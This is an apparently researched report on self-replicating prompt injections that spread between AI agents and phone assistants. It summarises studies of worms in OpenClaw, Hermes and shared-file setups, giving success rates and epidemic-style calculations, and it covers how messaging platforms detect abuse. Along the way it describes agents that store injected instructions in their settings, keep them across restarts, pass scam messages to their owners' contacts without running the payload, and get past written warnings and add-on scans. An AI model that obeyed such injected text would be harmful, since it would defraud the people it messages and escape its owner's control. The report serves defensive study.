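As of early December 2026, no criminal campaign is publicly known to have used victims' own agents to send scams to their contacts. The Atlas attack was a demonstration, and SafeBreach found no sign that anyone had used its Gemini attack on real users.

Two sources refer to real harm, but neither clearly describes a real attack through a user's contacts. The Star reported that Michael Freeman of the security company Armis said customers had suffered breaches through OpenClaw. He gave no details, so the breaches may not have involved messages to contacts. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm in the Atlas demonstration as real rather than potential. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and explanation, and the explanation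 calls the attack a proof of concept.

Criminals may have had little reason to attack users through phone agents. They can already take over accounts through fake login pages, linked devices and malware, and these methods also work on people who have no agent. An attack through agents would reach fewer people and might stop working after an update.

Such a campaign could also go unnoticed. Recipients would see an ordinary message from a friend, and the friend might assume that someone had stolen a password. An investigator could identify the agent as the cause only with a record of what it had read and done before sending the message.

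## How a message can spread from one agent to another

A message that a hijacked agent sends to its user's contacts can keep spreading without deceiving any person if the contacts' own agents pass it on. An attacker can try to cause this with a self-replicating prompt, a prompt injection that also makes the agent send the same instructions to others.

### The stages of replication

Suppose that one of the forty friends from the taxi errand also has an agent. The chain continues through his agent only if four things happen:

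1. The agent reads the message. If only the friend reads it, or a spam filter removes it, this route is closed.
2. The agent obeys the instructions instead of ignoring or reporting them.
3. The instructions survive until the agent next writes to someone. Unless it sends something during the same task, they have to be in its memory or settings.
4. The agent sends the instructions on intact. A summary that keeps the scam link but drops the instructions may still deceive a person, but it gives the next agent nothing to obey.

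A failure at any stage ends the chain at that agent. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, about 41% of agents would pass the message on, and all five agents in a line would do so only about 1% of the time. But when a sender writes to many agents, the chain continues if even one of them passes the message on.

Worms made of ordinary code, such as WeWorm, rarely fail at the last stage because a computer copies a program exactly. A language model usually writes each message anew, so it may change or leave out the part that makes the message spread.

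### Early tests with email assistants

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm that targets AI email assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of self-replicating attacks, explains that these assistants automatically stored incoming emails and looked them up when writing new ones. A malicious email could therefore end up in a message to someone else, whose assistant would also store it.

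Morris II showed that a prompt could copy itself between assistants, but only in a simplified test environment. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the malicious email.

OpenAI has since found similar weaknesses in its own models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the company discovered them in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for new prompt injections. OpenAI had GPT-Red try to make a model repeat the injection where others could read it. Attacks that spread through emails and files worked on a model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, and one that spread through Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

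According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, OpenAI disclosed these attacks on 25 September and had seen no effects outside simulations. OpenAI now trains future models to resist them.

### A worm among OpenClaw agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a worm could take lasting control of agents that people use. They ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer in an isolated network, where a program imitated a chat channel between them. One agent started out infected and had up to three attempts to infect another, each with up to eight turns of conversation. No human took part.

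The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or send the full instructions as text. The researchers combined each route with three payloads, the harmful actions the worm carried out besides copying itself. The payloads collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker, but none sent scams to people.

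The experiment covered five AI models, with 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the new agent stored the instructions in its settings, ran the payload after a restart, and passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation. Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials.

| Model | Stored the instructions | Ran the payload | Passed the instructions on | Did all three |
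|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The attack succeeded more often when the infected agent could try again after a refusal. Kimi-K2.5's rate rose from 22% after one attempt to 40% after up to three, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 54% to 78%.

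The infection also lasted. In 90 further trials, the instructions were still in the agent's settings after five restarts, and no agent removed them by itself.

Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw, is also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues adapted the add-on attack to Hermes, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for add-ons in OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans add-ons for dangerous commands and blocked the original versions every time, but the researchers found versions that passed the scan.

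None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 63% says little about assistants that use those companies' models.

### Why some copies decay

To see how far the worm could travel, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 chains for each route and stopped each one after five hops. A hop is one step from an infected agent to the next.

| Route | Success in the 2,250 single trials | Average length of chain | Success rate per hop |
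|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Add-on | 82% | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Text written by each agent | 55% | 3.0 hops | 74% |

An agent that shares a link or recommends an add-on passes on only an address or a name. The full instructions are stored elsewhere, so the fifth agent receives the same copy as the first. When an agent sends the instructions as text, its model writes them out again, and small changes build up. In the tests, firm orders turned into suggestions and precise directions became vague, so later agents had less reason to follow them.

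If the rate per hop stayed constant, 82% of add-on chains would survive five hops, compared with 22% of text chains. These figures may be too high for most agents, because the chain tests appear to have used only MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models.

If the instructions spread through a link or an add-on, defenders can also remove the web page or marketplace entry that holds them. Agents that are already infected can then no longer pass on the full instructions that way. Instructions sent as text have no central copy to remove, and their changing wording makes them harder to catch with a filter that looks for exact matches.

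*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports similar decay in chains of up to ten hops. In the tests, two agents met briefly and exchanged messages, after which each agent lost its record of the conversation and kept only what was in its files. Some messages promoted an idea, such as animal welfare or the dominance of one country, while others called for an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement.

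The ideas often changed as agents retold them. One message about American dominance became a note about the kind of computer system the agents ran on. Some altered messages spread as well as before, though little of the original idea was left. A scam that lost its link in this way might keep spreading without earning the fraudster anything.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to improve the messages over many rounds and found versions that agents usually copied word for word. Those copies kept both the content of the message and its ability to spread. An attacker can therefore get exact copies without a link or add-on, but has to find a message that agents will copy exactly.

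Where an agent stored the message also affected how often it spread. In the tests of actions, most infected agents put it in a file that the system loaded into their standing instructions at every start. These agents infected the next one in 55% of attempts. Agents that stored it in another file succeeded in 17%, mostly because they did not try to pass it on, which an agent is less likely to do if it doesn't read the file before writing to someone.

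### Agents that spread a payload without running it

In the OpenClaw tests, Kimi-K2.5 ran the payload in 48% of trials but passed on the instructions in 55%. It sometimes refused to run a suspicious command after a restart but still sent the instructions to other agents. The worm had stored the payload separately from the instruction to spread, so blocking one did not block the other.

OpenClaw lets owners restrict the commands that an agent may run. Zhang and colleagues tested this restriction with four of the models. The payload never ran, but agents still stored the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, almost as often as without the restriction. They could do this because OpenClaw handles outgoing messages and changes to files separately from commands.

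The researchers counted an attack as successful only if its payload ran, so the success rate was zero even though the worm was still spreading. Zhang and colleagues call agents that pass on the worm without running its payload "asymptomatic carriers", like people who spread a disease without feeling ill.

This matters especially for scams, because the outgoing message is itself the harm. An agent can send its user's friends a false request for money without running any program, so restricting its commands would not protect them.

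### What stopped the worm

One of OpenClaw's own safeguards, a sandbox, stopped the worm in these tests. The sandbox is a closed-off environment for the agent's tools, and OpenClaw discards any changes made inside it when a session ends. The worm could not reach the agent's real settings, so it was gone when the agent restarted. No agent stayed infected or passed the instructions on afterwards.

However, a sandbox might not stop an injected prompt from spreading if the agent is still allowed to send messages. The agent could read the prompt and forward it to others before the session ends.

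Written warnings were less effective. Without them, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials with the four models. A general call for caution reduced this to 55%, and an instruction to treat outside content as information, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning, not to change settings at an outsider's request, reduced it to 37%. Once the worm was in the settings, the warning and the attacker's instructions were in the same trusted file, and the agent often followed the attacker's instructions, which were more concrete.

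Papadopoulos and colleagues had much better results with a short warning about self-spreading ideas. The warning made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers searched for new messages to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its own files.

Several differences could explain why warnings worked better there. This warning described the threat directly, and the message had to persuade agents through conversation alone. Zhang and colleagues also used links and add-ons, and attacks using add-ons still succeeded 50% of the time with their most specific warning. The two teams also tested mostly different models.

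Few OpenClaw users seem to have turned on the safeguard that worked. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 104 configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None of the 82 files they could read had the sandbox switched on. Only three files placed restrictions on commands, and none of those three were among the 14 from active deployments.

Fourteen is a small sample, and even if it were random, up to about 23% of active deployments could have had the sandbox on. People who publish their settings may also differ from other users. Not all the owners were careless about security, since 29 of the 36 backup files required a login to connect to the agent, but a login doesn't help when the worm arrives in a chat the agent already reads.

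### Chats, social posts and shared files

The worm in OpenClaw had favourable conditions because an infected agent could speak directly to its target, answer its objections and try again. Papadopoulos and colleagues also had considerable success with direct messages, though results varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when the researchers put them in its settings, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones.

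Spreading a message through social posts was much harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and searched for messages that could spread through it, but found none. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When a post did infect an agent, the agent's own posts contained only a weakened version that never spread further.

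The researchers achieved moderate spread on the copy of Moltbook only by adding ordinary malware, which overwrote the agent's settings when it ran a program. On the real site, they found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with prompt injections there within 72 hours, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the lack of success.

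Shared files worked better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of three to 12 people, each with a personal OpenClaw assistant and a private memory. The assistants could not message one another. They read and wrote files for their users, who exchanged those files as colleagues or friends would. An attack spread in this way:

1. An assistant read a file containing hidden instructions and saved them in its memory.
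2. Later, its user asked it to write something unrelated, and the assistant included the attacker's material in the new file.
3. Another user received this file and asked their own assistant to read it.

In the main tests, infected assistants also sent each new file to an online service run by the attacker. The service put a complete copy of the instructions back into the file. The assistant therefore had to remember only the attacker's aim and how to use the service. The researchers ran 36 simulated groups twice with each model:

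| Model | Assistants that remembered the attacker's aim | Assistants that also remembered how to spread it | Runs that reached at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

Without the service, the attack was much weaker, mainly because assistants left the instructions out of the files they wrote. The researchers tested this version only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 21% of assistants remembered both the aim and how to spread it. The attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a fourth in 5%. Part of the difference may come from the model, since the researchers did not test DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the service.

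The results from chats, posts and files are consistent given the differences between these settings. An infected agent in a direct chat can repeat and explain its request, and an assistant gives a file its full attention because a user has asked it to read the file. A social post has neither advantage. Messages also decay as they spread, and links, add-ons and the attacker's service all solve this by supplying a fresh copy at each hop.

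Files can also remain dangerous for a long time. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the 60 time steps and caused 22 of that run's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected file again.

In these larger groups, more than half of the infected assistants infected no one, while the most active fifth caused 69% of infections. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which is enough for a chain to grow. This average fell below one as fewer uninfected assistants remained.

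The attack spread less often in personal settings than at work, at least without the attacker's service. It reached a second assistant in five of ten runs in simulated healthcare offices, two of ten for social gatherings and one of ten for personal productivity. The researchers suggest that the instructions fit naturally into formal briefings. The exact differences are uncertain with so few runs, but a casual message to a friend has less room for a long set of instructions than a report does.

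### What is different about phones

Every potential victim in these tests was an AI agent that read what the others produced. Today, a phone agent's messages go mostly to people, many of whom have no agent that reads their chats. Even a friend who has one may use it only to summarise a few notifications. The chain then ends at the first stage, whatever the message contains. Zhang and colleagues' projection for 40,000 agents does not capture this, because it assumes that each infected agent regularly meets several others.

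Friends also use different assistants, and an attack that works on one may fail on another. The tests of shared files gave everyone in a group the same model, and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. This took 109 test jobs for the easiest model and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, but a better-funded attacker could search for longer.

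A phone assistant may also give attackers fewer places to hide lasting instructions. OpenClaw's agents could rewrite the file that governed their behaviour, whereas the maker of a phone assistant usually controls its standing rules. But attackers can sometimes alter the assistant's memory, as SafeBreach showed with Gemini.

A malicious message may stop spreading if a user refuses to approve sending it, or if a friend who receives it finds it strange and phones to ask about it. But people can also spread an attack without realising it. In the simulations of shared files, users passed infected files to one another as part of their normal work. The simulated users' tasks were fixed in advance, so they could not become suspicious and stop, as real people might.

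Outside the laboratory, the closest match to the test conditions is a group chat in which several members have each connected an OpenClaw agent to their own account. One agent's message can then reach another agent without a person reading it first. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw installations in April 2026, a tiny number compared with the users of any large messenger.

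That gap may narrow as large companies release similar products. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, personal agents announced in August and September 2026 that run continuously, remember earlier sessions, and read and write their users' files. The researchers tested neither product, so it is unknown how well their safeguards would stop a self-replicating prompt.

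## How far a scam would travel: a worked calculation

A scam keeps spreading only while its reproduction number, R, stays above one. Nobody has measured R for phone agents, but a short formula shows what it depends on.

### The formula

Suppose that a hijacked agent sends its owner's contacts a message with hidden instructions for agents and a link that steals people's accounts. A recipient can become a sender through either one, so

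R = m × [a × q + (1 − a) × h].

- m is the number of new contacts who receive the message before the platform or the owner stops the account.
- a is the share of those contacts whose agents can read the message and send others.
- q is the chance that such an agent becomes a sender.
- h is the chance that a contact without such an agent loses control of their account, which then becomes a sender.

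Using invented values, let m = 100, a = 0.05, q = 0.4 and h = 0.002. Five of the 100 contacts have agents. On average, two of these agents start sending, and the other 95 people add 0.19 senders. R is 2.19, and agents account for 91% of it, although only 5% of contacts have one. If R stayed at this level, the fifth round would add about 50 accounts and the tenth about 2,500.

| Change to the example | R |
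|---|---|
| No change | 2.19 |
| Each account reaches only 20 contacts (m = 20) | 0.44 |
| Agents are ten times less likely to become senders (q = 0.04) | 0.39 |
| Nobody has an agent (a = 0) | 0.20 |

Each contact who gets the message adds 0.0219 senders on average, so R reaches one when m is 1 ÷ 0.0219, or about 46. If the platform stops every account at 45 contacts, the chain eventually dies out.

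*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for AI agents that write to one another. There, R is the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by the chance of infecting each one, so halving either factor halves R. With phone contacts, m has a stronger effect than q because it multiplies both routes. Cutting m to a fifth cuts R to a fifth, but cutting q to a tenth leaves R at 0.39, more than a sixth of its original value, because people can still fall for the link.

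The result also depends on how many people have agents. With m = 100, R passes one when about 2% of contacts have a suitable agent. With m = 20, the threshold is about 12%. A limit of 20 contacts could therefore work now and fail in a few years as more people get agents, even if the attack stayed the same.

### Which inputs are measured

The size of people's contact lists is fairly well known. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) covered all 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011. The median user had 99 friends, and the average was about 190. But m also depends on how soon someone stops the account, and no published study measures this for a hijacked agent, so 100 is a guess.

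The value of a is also a guess, since there seems to be no published count of people whose agents can both read and answer their chats. The roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw installations would be far less than 5% of any large messenger's users, but assistants that read notifications could raise the share considerably.

Researchers have measured something like q, but only in laboratories. In the OpenClaw trials by Zhang and colleagues, the worm completed its full cycle in 40% to 84% of attempts, depending on the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures two of the steps separately. After reading an infected file, assistants adopted the attacker's aim 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Infected assistants reproduced that aim in 69% of the files they wrote, but only about half as often with GPT-5.6 Luna. For that model, the combined chance of both steps is roughly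 one in four per file. A phone agent that sees only a short notification may be harder to infect, so 0.4 could be too high.

Of the values in this calculation, h has the closest evidence from real fraud. In Ho and colleagues' study of hijacked company email, the median successful attacker's rate was one in 542, or 0.0018. Most attackers captured no accounts, so the average across all attackers was lower. The rate in chat apps could be higher, because people there mostly hear from friends. If h were 0.01, a scam that reached 100 contacts per account could just about sustain itself without any agents.

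*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports R values of 1.26 to 3.53 for agents on Moltbook, but these can't be used as R here because they are based on mentions of tools and techniques, not infections. As Zerhoudi and colleagues point out, their formula also gives a value above one whenever any agent mentions the subject.

### When R is below one

A chain with R below one dies out, but it can still capture several accounts first. The original account captures R others on average, those capture R × R, and so on. The expected total, including the original account, is

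1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

This gives about 1.8 accounts when R is 0.44, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Epidemiologists call such cases stuttering chains, and *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) presents a method for estimating R from their sizes. The method could also be used on a messaging scam if a platform could tell which accounts belonged to the same chain.

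Losses can be high even when R is low, because R counts only people whose accounts become senders. A friend who sends the fraudster money but keeps control of their account does not raise R. In the version of the example with q = 0.04, R is 0.39 and the expected total is 1.64 accounts, which send 164 messages. If 2% of recipients pay (another invented figure), about three people lose money.

An attacker can also start many chains at once. If one public comment, like the one in the Atlas demonstration, took control of 1,000 agents, the same figures would give 164,000 messages and about 3,300 payments, even though every chain died out.

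R is an average, so individual chains can vary widely. If every recipient in the original example has the same independent chance of becoming a sender, 11% of first broadcasts capture nobody, and about 15% of chains die out by themselves even though R is 2.19.

In practice, some accounts would also spread a scam far more than others. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* explains that such variation makes large outbreaks possible even when R is below one. In the large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each of the three biggest spreaders was the agent whose files were read by the most other agents in its run. A sports club organiser with a thousand contacts could similarly spread a messaging scam much further than most users.

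### The projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents

Zhang and colleagues used their trial results to estimate how far a worm could spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Their model repeats the same cycle:

1. Each infected agent meets five others.
2. The worm infects each uninfected agent it meets at the success rate from the trials. With MiniMax-M2.5, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent at the start.
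3. Owners or security software clean 5% of the infected agents, which can then catch the worm again.

New infections slow down as fewer uninfected agents remain, until they only replace the agents that owners clean. The share of agents infected from then on is

1 − [−ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 + k × s)],

where c is the share cleaned per cycle, k is the number of agents met, s is the success rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for the most compliant and the most resistant model.

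| Model | New infections per infected agent in an early cycle | Lasting infection with 5% cleaned per cycle | Lasting infection with 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |

With MiniMax-M2.5, the worm's spread would nearly level off after seven or eight cycles. At 5% cleaning, about 38,800 of the 40,000 agents would then be infected at any time. Even with Kimi-K2.5 and 50% cleaning, the number would be about 14,800.

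The 4.2 covers only one cycle, so it is not directly comparable to the 2.19 in the phone example. An agent with a 5% chance of being cleaned each cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average and can infect others in each of them. Whether the worm persists depends on the ratio of infection speed to cleaning speed, which is therefore much higher, between 21 and 32. A messaging account that the platform blocks after one broadcast cannot spread the scam in later cycles.

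The projection assumes that agents keep meeting new peers. If an agent talked only to the same five agents and caught the worm from one of them, it could infect at most four others until someone cleaned one, so a high success rate would matter much less. *Models of epidemics* compares outbreaks among people who meet at random with outbreaks among people who meet the same contacts every day. Repeated contact made outbreaks smaller, and overlapping circles of contacts made them smaller still. The difference was largest at four contacts a day, the lowest number compared and close to the projection's five.

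The calculation also assumes even mixing, meaning that an agent is equally likely to meet any other. Other research on agents does the same. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) pair agents at random in every round, and an infection persists if the chance of catching it in a meeting is more than twice the chance of recovering in a round. This assumption makes the calculation easier but leaves out families, workplaces and countries. *The Failure of R0* notes that a disease with R above one can still die out when its spread depends on location, because it also has to get from the first group into others.

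Finally, each result in the table assumes that all 40,000 agents use the same model and are equally easy to infect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real owners change their settings, people may notice odd requests, and busy channels make a malicious message less prominent. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did in the laboratory.

If only one in 20 of the people a phone agent writes to has an agent, the 4.2 new infections per cycle in their model become 0.21. The worm then dies out with 50% cleaning, but with 5% cleaning it still ends up in about 73% of the agents, provided that each cycle brings new contacts. So even when few people have agents, the outcome can depend on how quickly someone notices and cleans an infected agent.

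### Friends of friends

People's friends often know one another, so some of a scam's messages go to people who have already received it. Ugander and colleagues found that among the friends of a Facebook user with 100 friends, 14% of all possible pairs were friends too. If one of those friends becomes the next sender, about 14 of their contacts have already received the message, and one more is the person who sent it. A second sender who also writes to 100 contacts would reach only 85 new people, and R would fall from 2.19 to 1.86. The overlap grows in later rounds as the scam spreads through the same group of friends.

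But people's friends also tend to have more friends than they do. A user with 100 friends had about 27,500 different friends of friends, compared with 9,900 if each friend also had 100 friends and no two shared any. Those friends had about 400 friends each on average. If every captured account wrote to all its contacts, R would be close to nine in the second round. A limit of 100 contacts per account removes the effect of these larger friend lists, so a sending limit has the greatest effect on the best-connected users.

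Protecting only those users may not be enough. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues examined email address books at a large university and messages sent within a department of a large company. Preventing an epidemic would have required protecting the best-connected 10% of users in the address-book network, but 87% in the network of people who had recently exchanged email. An attacker could switch between the two networks by changing where the virus looks for addresses.

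Agent users may also cluster, because friends recommend products to one another and often work in the same field. If 5% of all people have a suitable agent but 20% of an agent user's friends do, R rises from 2.19 to 8.16 with the other values unchanged. The limit of 20 contacts would then reduce R to 1.63, so the chain would keep growing.

People who aren't vaccinated against measles often live together. In simulations from *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks*, full clustering raised the average number of people infected by the first case, compared with no clustering, by 61% when the chance of transmission was lowest and by 18% when it was highest. Clustering among agent users could have a similar effect on scams, but nobody has published data on how many agent users are friends with one another.

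### When friends use different assistants

Suppose the contacts in the example who have agents are split evenly among four assistants, and the attack works on only one of the four assistants. The share of contacts who have a vulnerable agent falls from 5% to 1.25%, and R falls to 0.70.

Phone viruses once faced a similar barrier. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2009) used a phone company's records to simulate a virus that could infect only phones with the operating system it was written for. The virus sent itself to everyone in an infected phone's address book, which the study approximated as the people the user had communicated with in a month.

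Below a market share of about 9.5%, the users of one system formed small groups with few links between them. The virus could infect one group within hours but could not reach the rest. At the time, the largest system ran on only about 3% of all phones, which the researchers gave as the main reason why no major outbreak had happened. In the formula, q was one because every vulnerable phone that received the virus became infected, and h was zero. A threshold of 9.5% therefore corresponds to ten or eleven onward contacts per phone.

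The barrier has probably weakened for agents, because two assistants may run on the same AI model. One attack may then work on both, although their filters and permissions can differ. The relevant figure is the share of phones with the weakness, which may be larger than any single product's market share.

An attacker can also get around the barrier by writing to strangers. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) describes simulations in which a virus tried random phone numbers instead of the address book. For an operating system with a small market share, this caused larger outbreaks, because the virus was no longer confined to one island. FluBot mostly texted strangers too. But a message to a stranger doesn't come under a friend's name, so h would probably fall.

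### Group chats and forwarding limits

In the formula, m counts people, not messages, and a single post in a group chat can reach hundreds. When WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at a time in 2019, a group could have up to 256 members. One message forwarded to five full groups could therefore reach almost 1,300 people if no one belonged to more than one of the groups. With the example's values, that would produce about 28 new senders.

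*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* makes a similar point: a forum where every agent reads every post could sustain a worm once it had more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model in the paper. A family chat rarely has that many agents, but a large hobby group might.

Group chats that share members can also make outbreaks easier to start but smaller overall. *Is Network Clustering Detectable in Transmission Trees?* cites research that found this pattern in networks of overlapping groups. It also cites an objection that adding groups to the models made the number of contacts vary widely from person to person, and that this variation may cause part of the effect.

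In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) used real WhatsApp group memberships to simulate how a false story would spread if each person could forward it to 5, 20 or 256 groups. They collected data, most of it about politics, from 6,470 public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked groups that had a member in common. Some users in India belonged to more than 300 groups.

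The limit of five slowed the story by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a limit of 256, but it did not stop a story that people were very likely to share. The researchers chose the probability of sharing, so the simulation doesn't show how often people pass on a real scam. The simulation also left out private chats, where most conversations take place.

The limit of 20 contacts in the earlier example stopped the chain because it capped each account's total. In the main version of the WhatsApp simulation, people who had seen the story kept getting new chances to share it, so a forwarding limit could delay the spread but do little to end it. In another version, the story lost its appeal after a set time. It reached more than half of the users if it lasted at least 100 rounds, and nearly all users usually shared it if it lasted 150. A platform could have prevented much of this spread by disabling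 forwarding of the story after about 50 rounds.

Balthrop and colleagues proposed throttling, which limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while normal traffic rarely involved more than one new web server a second. A limit of one new connection a second would have slowed Nimda by a factor of 400, so a day's spread would have taken more than a year. An agent that sends a scam to only a few friends an hour writes at a rate much closer to its owner's, so a limit that doesn't disrupt ordinary users would slow it far less.

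An hourly or daily limit reduces m only if someone stops the account in time, because m is the sending rate multiplied by the time the account stays active. At 20 new contacts a day, a hijacked account would pass the example's threshold of 46 on the third day.

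## What messaging platforms can detect and block

How long a hijacked account stays active depends mostly on the platform, because the owner may not know anything is wrong. Every large messenger has an anti-abuse system, meaning the rules, detectors and penalties it uses against spam, fraud and automated accounts. Platforms designed these systems mainly to catch people who register many accounts and message strangers. A misled phone agent uses an established account and messages its owner's friends, so many of the usual warning signs are missing.

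### Seven signals and a hijacked agent

*Stopping Abuse*, a 2019 WhatsApp paper, describes how the company detects abusive accounts. WhatsApp checks accounts at registration, while they send messages, and when other users block or report them. Software trained on earlier abuse weighs many signals together, because few of them prove abuse on their own. In WhatsApp's example, a five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certainly abusive.

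The table compares typical signals with the agent from the taxi errand, which sends a scam link to forty of its owner's friends.

| Signal | What usually looks suspicious | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Someone registered the number minutes or days ago | The account has years of normal use |
| Device and login | A new device, or a network linked to earlier abuse | The owner's usual phone, with no new login |
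| Sending rate | Many messages within seconds | Unusual if all forty go out at once |
| Share of strangers | Most recipients have never written to the sender | All recipients know the sender |
| User reports | Many recipients block or report the account | Probably few reports at first |
| Links and content | A known malicious link, or the same text many times | Like any other scam, if the platform can read it |
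| Touch patterns | Input that a hand would be unlikely to produce | Perhaps recognisable as software, but so is an honest agent |

Account age and login history work well against account thieves. The criminals who took over LINE accounts in Japan had to log in from their own devices, which LINE could detect. A phone agent needs no new login. An agent that uses a gateway or a web messenger appears as an extra linked device, but the owner may have approved it months earlier.

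The sending rate is a more useful signal. Few people write to forty friends within a minute. WhatsApp often suspended accounts that the Brazilian malware had hijacked, but only after the messages had gone out. Blocking every burst of messages would also interrupt honest people who are sharing a new number, announcing a birth or inviting guests to a wedding.

Platforms can detect many spam accounts because they message strangers, who have not saved the sender's number and rarely reply. A phone agent spreading a scam messages people who have its owner in their contacts and may have chatted with the owner for years. A detector that treats this history as a sign of trust would rate the scam as safer than a legitimate first message from a plumber.

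User reports can correct this, but they take time. A friend who recognises the scam may phone the owner instead of reporting the account, just as some recipients in the Indiana experiment contacted the supposed sender. This warns the owner but not the platform. A friend who believes the message has no reason to report it until money is missing.

Touch patterns are the only signal in the table that might reveal an agent directly, but they would reveal it just as clearly when it sends a harmless message, such as a dinner address.

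### What end-to-end encryption hides

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a chat can decrypt them. The company can't see the text, photos, files or links that pass through its servers, so it can't search messages for a scam link or notice that forty friends received the same request for money.

When messages are encrypted, a platform can still record which account sent something, to whom, when and how often, along with the account's device type, network address and groups. Most of the signals in the table rely on this information, so encryption doesn't affect them.

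WhatsApp can still act on message content in two ways. The app can check a link for suspicious characters on the phone, without sending the message to the company. And when someone reports an account, WhatsApp receives the last five messages that the account sent to that person. WhatsApp can therefore learn more about a scam from one friend's report than from all the traffic data, because the report includes the scam messages.

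WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption, so Tencent can examine messages on its servers. This access makes it easier to find copies of a known scam and to remove a malicious link from every chat at once. It would help less against an agent that wrote a different message to each friend, and it reduces users' privacy.

Encryption doesn't hide messages from the agent, because the agent reads them after the phone decrypts them and writes new ones before the phone encrypts them.

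### WhatsApp's bans and limits

In 2019, WhatsApp said it banned more than two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. About 20% of the bans came at registration, and more than 75% came without a recent user report. In the first half of 2025, it removed 6.8 million accounts it had linked to scam centres, many before the criminals had used them.

India requires WhatsApp to publish monthly figures. In January 2025, the company banned about 9.97 million Indian accounts, including 1.33 million (13%) before any user had reported them. That share is far below the one in the 2019 paper. The two figures cover different kinds of ban and count reports differently, so they do not show that detection became worse, but they suggest that WhatsApp still depends heavily on its users to find abuse.

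None of these totals separates hijacked accounts from accounts that criminals registered themselves. They also don't show how many honest users lost their accounts by mistake, so a rising number of bans could mean better detection, more fraud or more errors.

Sending limits work even when the platform has not recognised a scam. In January 2019, WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at a time worldwide, and it later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25%. In April 2020, it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards, and it reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages.

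These figures come from the company itself and measure forwarding, not fraud. People may also have forwarded less for other reasons, since the second change came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the topics people shared were changing quickly. Still, the 70% fall is large and suggests that a little extra effort stops many people from passing something on. An agent, however, can repeat a step without tiring, and it can avoid the rule by writing a new message to each contact, because the rule applies only to forwarded messages.

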